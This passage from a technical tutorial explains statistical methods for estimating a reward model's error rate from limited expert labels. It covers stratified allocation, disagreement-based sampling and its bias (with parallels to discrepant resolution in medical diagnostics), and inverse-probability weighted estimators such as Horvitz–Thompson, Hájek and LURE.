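With strata from the larger model, Neyman allocation did worse than proportional allocation on 26 of the 34 tasks and worse than uniform sampling on 12. The team then *calibrated* the predictions, adjusting them so that, for example, images with a predicted accuracy of 80% were classified correctly about 80% of the time. After calibration, Neyman allocation did better than proportional allocation on 24 tasks. But the calibration used the labels of half of each dataset, which is more than an auditor with 200 expert labels would have.

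Calibration on old data may not help if the new data differ. Fogliato and colleagues also tested a model on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. On images taken under conditions not covered in the model's training, Neyman allocation generally did worse than proportional allocation and often worse than uniform sampling. A reward model faces a similar shift when a newly trained chatbot writes responses unlike those in earlier audits.

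Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges' scores. On preference data, allocating labels by the judges' predicted spread changed the mean squared error by between −7% and +4% compared with proportional allocation. Across 19 question-answering systems, where people judged whether a cited source supported each answer, the change ranged from −49.5% to +71.7%. For the system with the worst result, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the predicted spread was small and the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

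Another solution is a *pilot*, in which experts label a small first sample from each stratum and the auditor uses the results to divide the remaining labels among the strata. But small samples measure spread poorly. If the reward model is wrong on 10% of the pairs in a stratum and the pilot includes ten pairs from that stratum, there is a 35% chance that the experts find no errors. In that case the estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman's formula assigns no further labels to the stratum.

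Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate also makes that estimate too low on average when error rates are below 50%. If the pilot happens to find too few errors in a stratum, the stratum gets few additional labels and the low figure stays largely uncorrected, while a stratum with too many pilot errors gets more labels, which dilute the high figure.

In Liu, Zou and colleagues' experiments, pilots used about a fifth of the labels and rarely improved the estimates enough to justify using them. On preference data, dividing the remaining labels according to the pilot gave a mean squared error that was at best equal to that of proportional allocation and at worst 60% higher. With 250 labels for each question-answering system, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one system, and 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the pilot's allocation with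 one based on automatic scores improved the estimates for most question-answering systems, but it helped in only one of eight comparisons on preference data. The team recommends starting with proportional allocation unless earlier human labels from a similar task support a different allocation.

### Methods that learn the allocation

Two methods from 2026 try to get the benefit of Neyman allocation without relying on a single uncertain guess. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, choose the stratum for each new label after seeing all the earlier ones. If stratum h contains Nₕ pairs and already has nₕ labels, one more label reduces the variance by an amount proportional to

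Nₕ²sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)).

If the auditor knew every sₕ, giving each label to the stratum with the largest value would produce the best allocation. Since the auditor doesn't, TS-Neyman randomly draws a plausible value of sₕ² for each stratum from the range that fits the labels so far. This range is wide for a stratum with few labels, so the draw will sometimes be high and the stratum will get another label.

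The team tested the method with budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. Two tests used artificial pools with five strata. A third used online comments, which the team divided into five equal groups by a classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31% of the comments in the lowest-confidence group and 2% in the highest. The team compared the method with an *oracle*, an allocation that uses the true spread in each stratum.

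On the comments, TS-Neyman's mean squared error was at most 8% above the oracle's and between 7% and 14% below that of equal allocation, which is also proportional allocation here because the groups are the same size. The simulations were somewhat noisy, and TS-Neyman's apparent 10% advantage over the oracle at 100 labels is probably luck.

A simpler method, which used the current estimate of the spread as if it were exact, did much worse. Its mean squared error was 1.8 times the oracle's at 100 labels and 34 times at 2,000. If the first few labels in a stratum show no errors, this method estimates a spread of zero and stops sampling there. Labels from other strata cannot correct that estimate, so the method's error relative to the oracle's grows with the budget.

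TS-Neyman needs the label for each pair before it can choose the next one, which is awkward if doctors return labels in batches. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the method approaches the oracle's precision as the number of labels grows, but the proof doesn't guarantee accurate intervals at 200 labels. TS-Neyman uses the same labels to choose the allocation and estimate the error rate, as a pilot sample does.

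Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, fix the whole allocation before any labelling. A smaller language model answers each test question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers have the same meaning form one stratum, and the method divides the rest into four equal groups by how varied the answers are. If cₕ is the average share of answers that match the most common one, the number of labels for a stratum is proportional to

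Nₕ × (√(cₕ(1 − cₕ)) + 0.75).

The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation and never exceeds 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. A question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labeled as one in the most certain stratum. This limits the damage if the smaller model is confident about questions that the tested model gets wrong.

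The team tested the method on four benchmarks with pools of 198 to 12,032 questions. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to match the precision of uniform sampling, for instance 144 instead of 200 on a test of academic knowledge.

A closer comparison on that test, with a different pair of models, separated the effect of stratifying from the effect of how labels were allocated among the strata. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, proportional allocation within the same strata reduced the mean squared error by 8.6%, the new method by 16.3% and the oracle by 17.2%. Differences at any single budget are less reliable. At 100 labels, the method beat the oracle by five percentage points, which must be simulation noise because the oracle is the best possible allocation for those strata. Five strata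 gave a better average result than two, three or eight.

An auditor could apply this to a reward model by having an AI judge compare each pair ten times, then stratifying the pairs by how evenly its verdicts split. The published tests used only questions with checkable answers, so they do not show how well the method would work on pairs where experts often disagree.

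## Labelling only where judges disagree, and the bias this causes

If doctors read 200 pairs drawn at random from the 2,000 disputed medical pairs, they will find the reward model wrong on about 120. A uniform sample of 200 pairs from the whole pool would cost the same to label but reveal only about 40 errors. The reward model and the lay rater chose different responses in each disputed pair, so the expert's label shows which of them was wrong. Disagreements with an AI judge or a second reward model can be used in the same way, and either can judge the whole pool for very little money.

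Disputed pairs are therefore a good place to look for errors, but a poor basis for estimating how common errors are, because they differ from the rest of the pool. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on what the auditor assumes about the unchecked pairs.

### Searching for errors

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement to find wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a language model can calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to help produce the reference answers. Five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recomputed the answers to all 1,047 test questions without seeing the originals, and agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and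 new answers differed most. The original answers matched the physicians' on 10 of the 50, and the recomputed answers matched on 37.

Correcting such errors can be worth the expense. The team trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 50 questions the physicians had checked, the first copy reached 38.4% accuracy and the second 51.9%.

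Estimating how many of the benchmark's answers are wrong from those 50 questions is much harder, because the team picked the most contested cases. The original answers were wrong on 80% of them. Across the test set, the recomputed answer conflicted with the original on 286 questions, and the team concludes that at least 27% of the originals are likely wrong. But that figure counts all disagreements, including some where the new answer is wrong. If the originals were wrong on 80% of the 286, that would be 229 questions, or 22% of the test set, and 80% is probably too high for the milder conflicts.

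The 601 questions on which the old and new answers agreed may also contain errors, and the physicians' 50 questions included none of these questions. Language models helped produce both sets of answers and could have made the same mistakes in both. Ye and colleagues point out that a vote among five copies of one model cannot catch an error that all five make.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) keeps the search for problems separate from the measurement of quality. Six language models label messages from tutoring sessions, and experts help revise the labelling instructions where the models disagree. The paper evaluates the result on sessions that were not used in the revision, with labels that experts agreed on.

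Labelling only the disputed pairs, however many, also won't reveal the 800 errors in the medical pool that the reward model shares with the lay raters. These are the errors an audit most needs experts to catch, such as a confidently stated falsehood that patients believe and the reward model scores highly.

### Three wrong estimates from correct labels

Even if every doctor's verdict is right and the auditor makes no arithmetic mistakes, an audit based on disagreement can produce an estimate far from the true error rate of 20%.

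| How the auditor uses 200 labels | Average result | Apparent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 200 disputed pairs and reports the share of errors | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Labels 160 disputed and 40 agreed pairs and reports the share of errors | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Labels 200 disputed pairs and counts every agreed pair as correct | 12% | ±1.4 points |

The first auditor treats the whole pool as if it were disputed. The second finds about 96 errors in the disputed pairs and 4 in the agreed ones, or 100 errors in 200 labels. This gives an estimated error rate of 50%, which is much too high because disputed pairs make up 80% of the sample but only 20% of the pool.

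The third auditor remembers that only a fifth of the pool is disputed and multiplies 60% by 0.2. This looks more careful, but it assumes that the reward model is right whenever it agrees with the lay rater. To see what the assumption costs, let d be the share of pairs in dispute, a the error rate on disputed pairs and b the error rate on agreed pairs. Then

true error rate = d × a + (1 − d) × b = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 12% + 8%.

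The third auditor reports the 12% and leaves out the 8% of pairs on which the reward model and the lay rater are both wrong.

Labelling more disputed pairs does not reduce the bias. If an auditor paid doctors to read all 2,000 disputed pairs, the auditor would know the 12% exactly, but the estimate would still be 8 points too low. The ±1.4-point interval is the narrowest in the table, but it describes only the uncertainty about the disputed pairs.

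The 12% is valid only as a minimum error rate for the pool, since it counts only the errors the doctors found. Without labels on agreed pairs, the maximum is 92%, because the reward model could be wrong on all of those pairs, which make up 80% of the pool. The auditor with the 160/40 sample has labels on some agreed pairs and can remove the bias by weighting, although the estimate will be less precise than one from a uniform sample.

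An audit in *CompOrca* (2026) gives a sense of how large the bias can be. An AI judge decided five times whether each response in a large collection of training data complied with the user's request. Its verdicts were split on only about 4% of the responses, but a third of the 450 examples checked by humans came from that group. The judge's first verdict matched the human label on 83.3% of the 450.

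When the judges were unanimous, their verdicts matched the human labels 97.2% of the time, after weighting to the collection's proportions. When the judges split, the match rate was about 66%, as calculated from the published counts. Combining the two gives a match rate of about 96% for the whole collection, so the error rate is near 4%. The unweighted sample would have given an error rate of 17%.

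The same numbers imply that about two thirds of the judge's errors across the collection would be on responses where all five verdicts agreed, because there are so many of those responses. An audit restricted to split verdicts would have missed all of these errors. The estimate is rough, and given the interval around the 97.2%, the share could be anywhere from about one third to four fifths.

### A reward model that copies the lay raters' mistakes

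Counting agreed pairs as correct causes the most bias when the reward model and the lay raters make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely because developers often train reward models to predict lay raters' choices.

A second example has a pool of 10,000 pairs, with lay labels that are wrong on 20% of them. A reward model trained on similar labels agrees with the lay labels on 95% of the pairs. It is wrong on 250 of the 500 disputed pairs and on 1,750 of the 9,500 agreed pairs, where it has learned the raters' mistakes. Its true error rate is therefore 20%, the same as that of the reward model in the original example.

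| | Original reward model | Copying reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in dispute | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate on disputed pairs | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate on agreed pairs | 10% | 18.4% |
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Result if agreed pairs count as correct | 12% | 2.5% |

With 200 labels on disputed pairs, the auditor would report an error rate of 2.5% for the copying model, with an interval of about ±0.3 points. A developer who saw only the last row would think the other model made nearly five times as many errors. If a reward model reproduced every lay label, there would be no disputed pairs, and the audit would report no errors however bad the labels were.

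The audit underestimates the reward model's error rate by the share of pairs on which both judges are wrong. This share is 8% in the original pool and 17.5% for the copying model. If the original reward model and lay raters had kept their error rates of 20% and 16% but made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 3.2% of pairs (0.20 × 0.16). The estimate would then be 16.8%, which is still too low but much closer to the true 20%.

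An auditor can therefore reduce the problem by comparing the reward model with a judge that makes different mistakes. An AI judge may not meet this condition, since the three that Jha tested on MultiPref all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. A second reward model trained on the same lay labels is probably an even worse choice. The auditor needs expert labels on some pairs where the two judges agree to find out how many mistakes they share.

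### Discrepant resolution in medical testing

Medical researchers have debated the same shortcut, called *discrepant resolution*, for decades. To evaluate a new diagnostic test, they may run both it and an older, imperfect test on every patient. If the two results disagree, they use a third test (the *resolver*) to decide which is right. If the results agree, they assume both are correct.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against this practice when evaluating diagnostic tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, in which a definitive test also established who had the condition.

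| | Patients | New test wrong | Older test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests agree | 211 | 7 | 7 |
| Tests disagree | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| All patients | 220 | 8 | 15 |

The new test agrees with the older one on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The researchers then use the definitive test on the nine patients on whom the tests disagree, and correct the older test's result wherever it was wrong. The new test matches the corrected results on 219 patients, or 99.5%, but it was right on only 212, or 96.4%. Seven of its eight errors are among the patients on whom the two tests agreed, so the researchers don't find them.

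The effect on *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom a test detects, is larger. In the revised results, the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46 patients with the condition (98%), but it actually detected 44 of 51 (86%). The older test also missed six of the seven patients that the new test missed, so the calculation leaves out those six.

The procedure can only make the new test look better, because it may turn disputed results into agreed ones but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even flipping a coin in place of the third test would raise apparent agreement. With nine disputed patients, the coin would match the new test on four or five, and agreement would rise to about 98%.

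Higgins, Lombos and colleagues (2009), in *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, and a second bacterium, report a real case. They compared a commercial genetic test with their laboratory's own test for *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, a cause of respiratory infections. The commercial test detected 10 of the 11 specimens that the laboratory's test had found positive, a sensitivity of 91%. It also gave positive results on two specimens that the laboratory's test had found negative. A third test sided with the commercial test on all three disputed specimens, and the reported sensitivity rose to 14 out of 14, or 100%. (Two of the 14 appear to be specimens originally collected for the other bacterium, on which the laboratory's test had not been used.)

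Higgins and colleagues ran the third test on every specimen, including the agreed ones, but they accepted whatever result two of the three tests shared. The third test therefore could not correct an error that the commercial test and the laboratory's test had in common. The commercial test may be excellent, and the results on the disputed specimens do favour it, but the rise from 91% to 100% depends on the reclassification of a single missed specimen as negative.

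Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, explain the flaw in discrepant resolution by writing its reference result as a formula that includes the new test's result. The formula amounts to a majority vote among three tests, so the new test helps set the standard used to judge it.

They were also surprised to find that discrepant resolution is the best available method in some scenarios. Their comparison covers methods for studies with no perfect reference, such as treating the older test as correct. The reward model examples show how either method can be more accurate. When the reward model and lay raters err independently, they disagree on 29.6% of pairs. Having doctors resolve those disagreements changes the estimate from 29.6% to 16.8%, which is closer to the true 20%. For the copying model, it changes the estimate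 from 5% to 2.5%, which is further away. An auditor with doctors available can improve on both methods by also having the doctors read some of the pairs on which the reward model and lay raters agree.

The FDA recommends the same thing in its guidance, which describes two acceptable designs. Researchers can apply the definitive test to a random subset of all patients, or to every disputed patient and a random sample of the agreed ones. The second design needs adjusted formulas because the simple ones give biased answers. Researchers who check only disputed patients should report those results separately and leave the original comparison unchanged.

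Not everyone follows this advice. *Multicenter evaluation of BioCode GPP for syndromic molecular detection of gastrointestinal pathogens* used the results of retesting disputed specimens to calculate the test's reported agreement. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of retesting but does not use them to recalculate performance. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disputes. The study did not reclassify any results, because it had used the third test only on disputed specimens and that test could itself be wrong.

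### Partial verification bias

Discrepant resolution is one source of a more general problem called *partial verification bias*. This bias arises when test results influence who receives the definitive check, and researchers then calculate accuracy from the checked cases alone.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) illustrates this bias with a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 of them had the invasive procedure that definitively checks for coronary artery disease, and doctors were much more likely to order it after a positive scan.

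| Scan result | All patients | Checked | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the checked patients, 200 had the disease and the scan detected 195 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 97.5%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people who get a negative result, appears to be only 14.4%. Both figures are misleading because the checked group contains so few people with negative scans.

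The standard correction applies the disease rate among checked patients to everyone with the same scan result. About 46% of the checked patients with positive scans had the disease, which implies 650 cases among all 1,423 patients with positive scans. For negative scans the rate was 11%, which implies 144 cases among 1,265. The corrected sensitivity is 650/(650 + 144), or 81.9%, and the same correction raises specificity to 59.2%. The interval for sensitivity widens from 95–100% to 68–93% because only 44 patients with negative scans were checked.

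This correction assumes that the checked patients are representative of all patients with the same scan result. The general condition, called *missing at random*, is that among patients with the same recorded information, whether a patient was checked does not depend on whether the patient has the disease. This would fail if doctors ordered the procedure for patients who looked unwell in ways that nobody recorded.

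Arifin and Yusof also apply a method that does not make this assumption but makes others about how disease, scan results and checking are related. With this method, they estimate sensitivity at 71.2% and specificity at 64.4%. The two methods also imply very different disease rates, about 30% of all patients under the first and 49% under the second, and the data alone cannot show which method is right.

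In an expert audit, the auditor can make the assumption true by drawing pairs at random within the disputed and agreed groups. The assumption fails if people choose the pairs. Suppose lay reviewers pass agreed pairs to the doctors when an answer looks suspicious, which makes them twice as likely to pass on a pair the reward model got wrong as one it got right. The doctors would find errors on 18% of the agreed pairs they read, although the true rate is 10%. Even with correct weighting by group, the estimated error rate for the pool would be about 26.5% instead of the true 20%.

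Doctors who skip difficult pairs cause the same kind of bias, probably in the other direction. The auditor should therefore record every pair sent to a doctor, including those that come back without a verdict.

### Circularity in an AI dataset

Builders of AI datasets run into these problems when they use a model to choose what people relabel. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of short texts from the language-learning company Duolingo, labelled for what each reveals about its speaker, such as age group or diet. The original labels were inconsistent, but relabelling everything would have cost too much. The team had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet label a subset and compared its labels with the originals. The team then sent people about twice as many disagreements as agreements.

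The team later tested four language models on the relabelled texts, and one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came first on five of the nine labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a "possible circularity" and advise readers to consider it when interpreting Claude's scores. As precautions, the annotators made their first judgments without seeing the model's answers, and people decided the final labels.

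These precautions protect the labels but cannot make the sample representative. It is unclear whether the selection raised or lowered Claude's score relative to the other models'. Some disagreements were Claude's mistakes, and including more of those lowers its relative score. Others were mistakes in the original labels that Claude had avoided, and including more of those may raise it. Gao and colleagues call the result a difficult benchmark and say it is not an unbiased sample of the company's data.

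They also tested the models on the larger set from which the relabelled texts came, using new labels where they existed and the original labels elsewhere. Scores were substantially higher than on the relabelled texts alone, which were an unusually hard sample. On identifying child speakers, for example, F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from about 0.4 to above 0.7. Part of the increase probably reflects a different mix of texts, with more true examples of each label. But this test also resembles discrepant resolution, because relabelling concentrated on the disputes and left most of the agreed labels unchecked. Mistakes that the models share with the original annotators may therefore have raised the scores.

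### Comparing two reward models

Audits often compare the error rates of two reward models, A and B, and the difference can be estimated without bias by labelling only pairs where the models disagree. If both models must pick one response from every pair, then whenever they pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong. Such a pair adds nothing to the difference, whatever label the doctors would give it.

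Suppose A and B differ on 15% of the pool, which is 1,500 pairs, and A is right on 65% of those. B is then right on the other 35%. The difference is

0.15 × (65% − 35%) = 4.5 percentage points

in A's favour. The auditor draws 200 of the 1,500 pairs at random, has doctors label them, and multiplies the gap between the two models by 0.15. Both models have already scored every pair, so the auditor knows the 15% exactly. Forgetting to multiply would give a difference of 30 points.

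If q is the share of disputed pairs on which A is right, the standard error is

0.15 × 2 × √(q(1 − q)/200) = 0.30 × √(0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 1.0 point,

so the result is 4.5 ± 2.0 points. The factor of 2 appears because each pair that A gets right is also one that B gets wrong.

A uniform sample of 200 would include only about 30 pairs on which the models differ. Each pair then contributes +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if the two agree. The variance of these values is 0.15 − 0.045² ≈ 0.148, which gives

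1.96 × √(0.148/200) ≈ 5.3 points.

The interval of 4.5 ± 5.3 points includes zero, so the auditor could not tell which model was better. The auditor would need about 1,450 uniformly sampled labels to match the precision of the disagreement sample.

The same calculation can compare the reward model in the medical example with the lay raters, which a uniform sample of 200 was too small to do. The reward model is wrong on 60% of the disputed pairs and the lay label on 40%. Multiplying this 20-point gap by 0.2, the share of pairs that are disputed, gives 4 points, the difference between their overall error rates of 20% and 16%. With 200 labels on disputed pairs, the interval is ±2.7 points, which is narrow enough to show that the lay raters are more accurate. For the copying model the difference is zero, so the auditor would learn that it is no better than the lay labels, but not how often those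 labels are wrong.

Checking only the cases where two tests disagree is enough to find the difference in their total errors, but not the ratio. In the FDA's example, the older test made 15 errors and the new one made 8, a difference of 7. Among the nine disputed patients, they made 8 and 1, which is also a difference of 7. But those patients alone suggest that the older test makes eight times as many errors, when it really makes about twice as many. The FDA warns that checking disagreements can show which test is right more often but not by how much. That warning appears in a discussion of sensitivity and specificity, which require the number of patients with the condition, and checking only disputed patients cannot supply that number.

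A developer should avoid the same mistake with reward models. The 200 labels show that B's error rate on the pool is 4.5 percentage points higher than A's. They are equally consistent with error rates of 6% for A and 10.5% for B, or 40% for A and 44.5% for B. In the second case, the developer may not want to use either model.

The sample must also be drawn at random from all the pairs on which A and B differ. If the auditor picks those with the largest score margins, the result describes only those pairs. Random mistakes by the doctors also pull the estimated difference towards zero. If their verdicts were wrong on 20% of the disputed pairs, regardless of which model was right, the estimate would average 2.7 points when the true difference was 4.5.

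If the doctors may answer "no clear difference", the auditor can count pairs that get this answer as errors for neither model. When comparing more than two models, the auditor can skip every pair on which they all agree, since those pairs cannot affect any comparison. But to estimate any single model's error rate, the auditor also needs the doctors to label some of the pairs on which all the models agree.

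## Weighting a targeted sample back to the whole pool

The 160 disputed and 40 agreed medical pairs can still give an unbiased estimate of the true 20% error rate, even though their raw error rate was 50%. The auditor knows how much more likely disputed pairs were than agreed ones to be sent to the doctors, and can reduce their weight by the same factor. This correction works for any *targeted sampling*, meaning any design that gives some pairs a higher chance of being labeled than others.

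### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The *inclusion probability* of pair i, πᵢ, is the chance that the pair receives an expert label under the sampling design. Under uniform sampling it is 200/10,000, or 2%, for every pair. In the 160/40 design it is 160/2,000, or 8%, for a disputed pair and 40/8,000, or 0.5%, for an agreed one. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each labelled pair 1/πᵢ times, so a labelled disputed pair counts for 12.5 pairs and a labelled agreed pair for 200.

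As before, eᵢ is 1 if the reward model is wrong on pair i and 0 otherwise. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* adds up eᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled pairs and divides by the pool size N:

estimate = (1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. In *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, Zhao (2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that units with a lower chance of being observed should get more weight.

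The proof that it is unbiased takes two steps. Let Iᵢ be 1 if pair i receives a label and 0 if it does not, so that the estimate becomes a sum of Iᵢeᵢ/πᵢ over the whole pool. Only Iᵢ changes from one audit to the next, and its average over repeated audits is πᵢ. Therefore

average estimate = (1/N) Σ πᵢ × eᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ eᵢ,

which is the pool's error rate. The proof does not require independent draws or a good guess about where the errors are. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

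In the 160/40 design, the doctors find on average 96 errors in the disputed pairs and 4 in the agreed ones, so the average estimate is

(96 × 12.5 + 4 × 200) / 10,000 = (1,200 + 800) / 10,000 = 20%.

This is equivalent to the stratified estimate, but the weights also work when every pair has its own probability of being sampled. One more error among the disputed pairs raises the estimate by about 0.1 points, compared with 2 points for one more among the agreed pairs.

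### Dividing by the sum of the weights

In the 160/40 design the weights of the labelled pairs always add up to 10,000. If the auditor instead decides about each pair separately, giving each disputed pair an 8% chance and each agreed pair a 0.5% chance, the number of labels varies and so does the sum of the weights. The *Hájek estimator* divides by that sum instead of by N:

estimate = (Σ eᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ).

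*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an extreme example of how the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates differ. Ten units all have the value 1. Nine of them have a 50% chance of being observed, and the tenth has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If four of the nine are observed, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average is 0.8. If the tenth is observed too, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is exactly 1 in both cases, because every observed unit's weight, including the rare unit's huge one, enters both the numerator and the denominator.

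In the medical pool, with a separate sampling decision for each pair, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 4.2 points for Horvitz–Thompson and 4.1 for Hájek. If the auditor instead estimates the reward model's accuracy, which is 80%, the Horvitz–Thompson standard error rises to 12 points. This is because most agreed pairs are correct and each sampled one counts for 200, so the estimate changes a lot with how many happen to be sampled. The Hájek standard error stays at 4.1 because its estimates of accuracy and error always add up to 100%.

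The Hájek estimator has a small bias because it divides one random number by another. Here the bias is about 0.15 percentage points, negligible compared with the standard error of 4.1, and it shrinks faster than the standard error as the number of labels grows. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) also describes the Hájek estimator as more stable in most reasonable scenarios, with little added bias.

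Horvitz–Thompson can be more precise when the targeting is very good. Under Khan and Ugander's variance formula, it is more precise if the average weight of the pairs the reward model got wrong is less than half the average weight across the pool. In the medical example those averages are 87.5 and 162.5, so the two estimators are about equally precise. Khan and Ugander also derive an estimator whose variance in large samples is never higher than that of either of the other two, and here its standard error would be just under 4 points. But an auditor who can fix the counts at 160 and 40 gets a standard error of 3.9 points with no bias, so the choice of estimator matters mainly when the counts are left to chance or some labels go missing.

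### How many labels a weighted sample is worth

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts the weights into an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) writes it as

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

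For the 160/40 design this gives

10,000² / (160 × 12.5² + 40 × 200²) = 100,000,000 / 1,625,000 ≈ 62.

With labels on 62 uniformly sampled items, the 95% interval would be ±10 points. Under the stratified variance formula, this design's interval was ±7.6 points, which uniform sampling would need about 107 labels to match.

The two numbers differ because Kish's formula uses only the weights. As *balance* (2023), a description of a software package for weighting surveys, points out, the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. In effect it gives every labelled pair the variance of the whole pool, 0.16. But the agreed pairs, which carry nearly all the weight, have a variance of only 0.09. The disputed pairs have a variance of 0.24, but their weights are so small that this hardly matters:

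Kish: 0.16 × 1,625,000 / 10,000² = 0.0026

actual: (0.24 × 25,000 + 0.09 × 1,600,000) / 10,000² = 0.0015.

If the reward model were wrong on 20% of both groups, the two calculations would agree.

Kish's formula can also be too optimistic. When the auditor reweighted 200 old labels to a population with more drug-interaction questions, the estimate was as precise as one from about 88 new labels. The formula gives 100, because it doesn't account for the errors being more variable among the heavily weighted pairs. The formula is most useful before labelling starts, since it needs no verdicts and a very low figure is a sign that the design is lopsided. Once the doctors have given their verdicts, the auditor should compute the interval from the error rates they found.

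### Drawing pairs one at a time

If an auditor uses the first verdicts to decide which pairs to label next, inclusion probabilities become hard to calculate, because a pair's overall chance of being labelled depends on what the auditor would have done if the earlier verdicts had been different. But the auditor does know the chance each remaining pair had at each draw. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) uses these chances to build the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE). That paper is mainly about choosing training data, but *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies LURE to measuring the errors of a finished model, which is what an auditor needs to do.

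Suppose the auditor will label M pairs, drawn without replacement from a pool of N. At draw m, the chosen pair had probability q. The errors in the pool consist of those already found and those among the remaining pairs. Dividing the new verdict by q estimates the second part without bias, for the same reason that Horvitz–Thompson works. Each draw therefore gives its own unbiased estimate of the error rate:

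(errors found before draw m + eₘ/q) / N.

A plain average of these M estimates would also be unbiased, but it would count early verdicts more than late ones, since an early verdict reappears in every later estimate. Under uniform sampling of 200 pairs from 10,000, the first label would have a weight of 1.02 and the last 0.98. LURE gives the later estimates slightly more influence, which removes this imbalance. The result is

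estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘeₘ, where

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Each part of the weight has a simple meaning:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The leading 1 | The weight of every label under uniform sampling |
| N − m + 1 | The number of pairs still unlabelled before the draw |
| 1/((N − m + 1)q) | The chance under a uniform draw divided by the actual chance: 1/2 for a pair that was twice as likely, 4 for one that was a quarter as likely |
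| (N − M)/(N − m) | A factor that shrinks the correction as the labels cover more of the pool |

If the auditor labels the whole pool, the shrinking factor is zero and every weight is 1, which is correct because nothing is left to estimate. With 200 labels from 10,000 pairs, the factor is at least 0.98, so each weight is almost exactly the pair's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance.

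A pool of four pairs, A to D, shows the estimator at work. The reward model is wrong only on A, so the true error rate is 25%, and the auditor can afford two labels. A looks suspicious, so the auditor gives it a chance of 1/2 at the first draw and the others 1/6 each. If the first draw picks another pair and the doctors find no error there, the auditor raises A's chance to 3/4 for the second draw. A's weight is

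if drawn first: 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 1/2) − 1) = 2/3

if drawn second: 1 + (2/2) × (1/(3 × 3/4) − 1) = 4/9.

The other pairs contribute nothing, because the reward model is right on them.

| | Chance | LURE estimate | Unweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn first | 1/2 | 33.3% | 50% |
| A drawn second | 3/8 | 22.2% | 50% |
| A not drawn | 1/8 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | 43.75% |

LURE is right on average even though the auditor changed the probabilities after seeing a verdict. Its weights sum to M only on average, although Farquhar and colleagues state in an appendix that they always do. If A is drawn first and the other three pairs then have equal chances, the weights are 2/3 and 1, which sum to 5/3 rather than 2. LURE can therefore, like Horvitz–Thompson, give estimates of accuracy and error that do not add up to 100%.

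*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval for LURE from the spread of the single-draw estimates. The interval is accurate when there are many labels and no remaining pair's chance of being drawn is ever too close to zero.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of being labeled. If only disputed pairs are labeled, the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates average 12% and 60%, the same two wrong answers as before. Farquhar and colleagues show that the bias of LURE equals the number of errors among the excluded pairs divided by the pool size. If the auditor leaves out the 3,000 agreed pairs with the widest score margins, and the reward model is wrong on 5% of them, the estimate will average 1.5 points too low, however many labels the auditor collects.

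This problem commonly arises from ranking all the pairs by predicted error and labeling only the top 200. Every pair then has an inclusion probability of 1 or 0, and no weights can recover the error rate of the unlabeled pairs.

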